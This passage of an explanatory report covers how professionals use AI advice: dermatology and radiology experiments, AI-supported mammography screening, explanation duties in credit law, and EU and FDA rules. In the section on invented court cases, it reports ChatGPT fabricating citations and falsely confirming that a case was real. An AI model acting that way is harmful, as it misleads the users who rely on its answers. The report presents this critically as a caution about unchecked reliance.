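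An earlier study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), found that the form of AI advice matters. Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues had 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, diagnose skin lesions before and after seeing one of several kinds of help. Participants chose from seven diagnoses, some malignant and some benign.

When the AI gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, because it couldn't distinguish one benign diagnosis from another. It might suit a different decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Similar images with known diagnoses did not help either. Participants spent about 16 seconds using them, compared with 5 seconds for the probabilities, and looked at fewer images as the experiment went on.

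The least experienced people gained most from the AI. Experts gained only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis (as judged by how long they took). When they were confident, they were usually right already. Tschandl and Rinner therefore suggest that experts who are confident in a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it.

They then changed the probabilities in the format that had helped most when the AI was right, so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. A median gain in accuracy of 9.5% became a loss of 6.3%, and groups at every level of experience were vulnerable to being misled.

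### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors with access to an AI can also do worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

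Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, and others may never have received them because the doctors wrote their own questions. A doctor who asks about one symptom gets a less useful answer than a researcher who gives the model the whole case. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, everyone received a finished diagnosis, and the language model alone still did better than every group of radiologists. The radiologists would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

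Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why this happens. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various problems in chest X-rays, with and without help from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Most of these problems have no definitive test, so they judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

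With AI assistance, the radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate and took 4% longer. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The assistance helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a problem was absent. It did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

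Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both had looked at the same X-ray. The effect on a person's odds (the probability that a problem is present divided by the probability that it is absent) is roughly

new odds = old odds × r^b

where r is how much the AI's estimate should change the odds, and b is the weight that the radiologist gives it. With b = 1 the AI gets full weight, and with b below 1 it gets too little.

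Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks a problem is 20% likely, which is odds of 0.25. The AI reacts to the same shadow. For someone who had not seen the X-ray, its estimate would triple the odds, so r would be 3. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the correct r is only 1.1. The invented figures give these results:

| How the radiologist treats the AI's estimate | New odds | New probability |
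|---|---|---|
| Correctly (r = 1.1, b = 1) | 0.28 | 22% |
| As independent, with full weight (r = 3, b = 1) | 0.75 | 43% |
| As independent, with too little weight (r = 3, b = 0.5) | 0.43 | 30% |

In the last row, the radiologist underweights the AI and still changes their mind too much. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would move them towards 43% and make this case worse. Telling them what the AI has and hasn't seen would be more useful. In this experiment, the AI saw only the X-ray, and the radiologists' estimates improved when they also had the patient's history.

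### Sending cases to the AI, a doctor or both

If doctors are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, a hospital could decide in advance who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best rule for dividing X-rays among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with AI. The rule depended on the AI's estimate and on how serious a missed diagnosis would be.

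The best rule for assigning cases mostly sent them to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to both. The AI handled those where it was confident that nothing was wrong. When a missed diagnosis was serious enough, radiologists read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the rule could reduce errors and save about $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

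Nobody has tested this rule on new patients. It covers one problem at a time, and radiologists who knew they received only the difficult cases might read them differently. It also conflicts with the provisional design table's advice to show a warning and the evidence when confidence is low. In this experiment, showing radiologists an uncertain estimate did more harm than good, so a product team might do better to pass the case to a radiologist without the estimate. Radiologists better trained to combine the estimate with their own judgment might still benefit from seeing it.

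A Swedish trial tested a more cautious form of routing on real patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, two radiologists read each mammogram scored 10, and one read each of the others.

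| | Two radiologists | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The 12% fall in AusDoc's headline is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. The improvement in detection was significant.

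This is the best evidence here that AI can help professionals with high-risk decisions, because it comes from ordinary screening with patient follow-up. A radiologist reads every mammogram, and the AI's score determines which ones get a second reader. This design doesn't depend on a radiologist noticing every AI error. But it's impossible to tell from the women's results how much of the benefit came from this routing and how much from the AI's marks on the mammograms.

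Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. Software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is reassuring about overreliance, but we would also expect it if the chatbot had little effect on the doctors' medical decisions.

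### Reasons for the lender and reasons for the applicant

In credit, an explanation can serve both a loan officer deciding whether to accept the AI's recommendation and a refused applicant who wants to know what to correct or contest.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant missed three payments last year. A loan officer can check this against the bank's records before deciding. If someone else with the same name missed the payments, the applicant is most likely to catch the error, but only if the lender tells them that the missed payments counted against them.

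The applicant therefore needs a faithful explanation, even if the officer can do without one. If the lender cites low income when the real reason was the missed payments, the applicant may spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again.

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required lenders that refuse credit to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be those that the lender actually used, even if its model is complicated, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying what length would have been enough or what the lender has on file.

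The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach that result. A counterfactual explanation of how much different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula would not be. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which then decides what she may see.

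In Haag's meta-analysis, counterfactual explanations had no clear benefit for people making decisions with AI advice. They may still help applicants, whom those experiments did not study. Suppose a lender rejects someone partly because its records wrongly show missed payments. If the explanation is "With no missed payments, you would have been accepted," the applicant can see the mistake and object. "With €200 more income, you would have been accepted" may be equally true but would leave the mistake hidden. A lender should therefore show the data it used as well as the counterfactual.

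A lending decision can count as automated even if a loan officer approves it. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose officers accept nearly every score may therefore owe applicants the explanation the law requires for automated decisions.

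### Court cases that don't exist

Law provides an unusually clear example of people skipping a quick check. When a chatbot cites a court case, a lawyer can confirm whether it exists by searching a legal database for a minute or two.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief with several cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The passenger's lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

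Checking a chatbot's citations is well worth the expense. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a two-minute search always exposes an invented case, each check costs $10. Even if the only harm were a $5,000 fine, the action threshold, above which skipping the check makes sense, would be 1 − 10 ÷ 5,000, or 99.8% confidence that the case is real. No lawyer has grounds for that much confidence in a chatbot's citation. But one of the lawyers told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases, and someone who thinks an error is impossible sees no reason to check.

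Lawyers continued to cite nonexistent cases after the problem was widely publicized. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

These lawyers were personally responsible for what they filed, so responsibility alone doesn't ensure that people check. Court records can't show how often responsibility does lead lawyers to check, though, because a lawyer who finds an invented case deletes it before filing.

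Software could do much of this check by looking up every citation before a lawyer files a document and listing those it can't find. That would have caught the 18 missing cases. Someone would still have to read the cases it did find, because some real cases cited in the same claim lacked the quoted passages or didn't support the argument.

### What the rules require

Laws on AI in professional work mostly require that people can understand a system's output and override it. The EU's AI Act sets such duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring of individuals and many medical devices. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of them.

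| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and receives information on its accuracy and risks | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and can override it | The same dates |
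| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can get an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A person can get an intelligible explanation of an automated decision | May 2018, with the ruling in February 2025 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit | 1977 |

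Article 86 covers credit scoring but not medical devices. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the part of the Act that defines those systems, though not Article 86 itself. It is therefore unclear how far a credit applicant can rely on the article before December 2027.

The trial with the traffic light gives some support to Article 13's requirement to provide information on accuracy, although doctors in that trial also saw a rating for each case. A general accuracy figure in a manual would probably help less. The requirement that users can interpret the output is easier to meet formally than in practice. A developer might offer a heatmap as evidence of compliance, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model.

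Article 14 requires that overseers be aware of automation bias and able to override the AI. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and could ignore ChatGPT, yet its errors lowered their scores. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could also override every suggestion. Oversight is more likely to work if the overseer has information that the AI lacks, a second reader, or an independent warning about a particular case. A hospital could meet the article's wording without providing any of these.

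The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI that reads X-rays still counts as a medical device.

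Software can meet the legal condition by showing reasons that a doctor can review, even if most users never read them. The experiments measure whether doctors read the reasons and catch the errors. The FDA could get closer to the purpose of the rule by asking developers to test their software with some wrong recommendations and report how many errors users catch.

The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, is also more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. The 2022 version favoured lists of options, on the view that they leave more of the judgement to the doctor. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted wrong advice far more often when it topped a list of five than when it was a single diagnosis. The cases involved scans, which the exemption excludes, but the result gives regulators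 little reason to assume that lists make doctors more independent.
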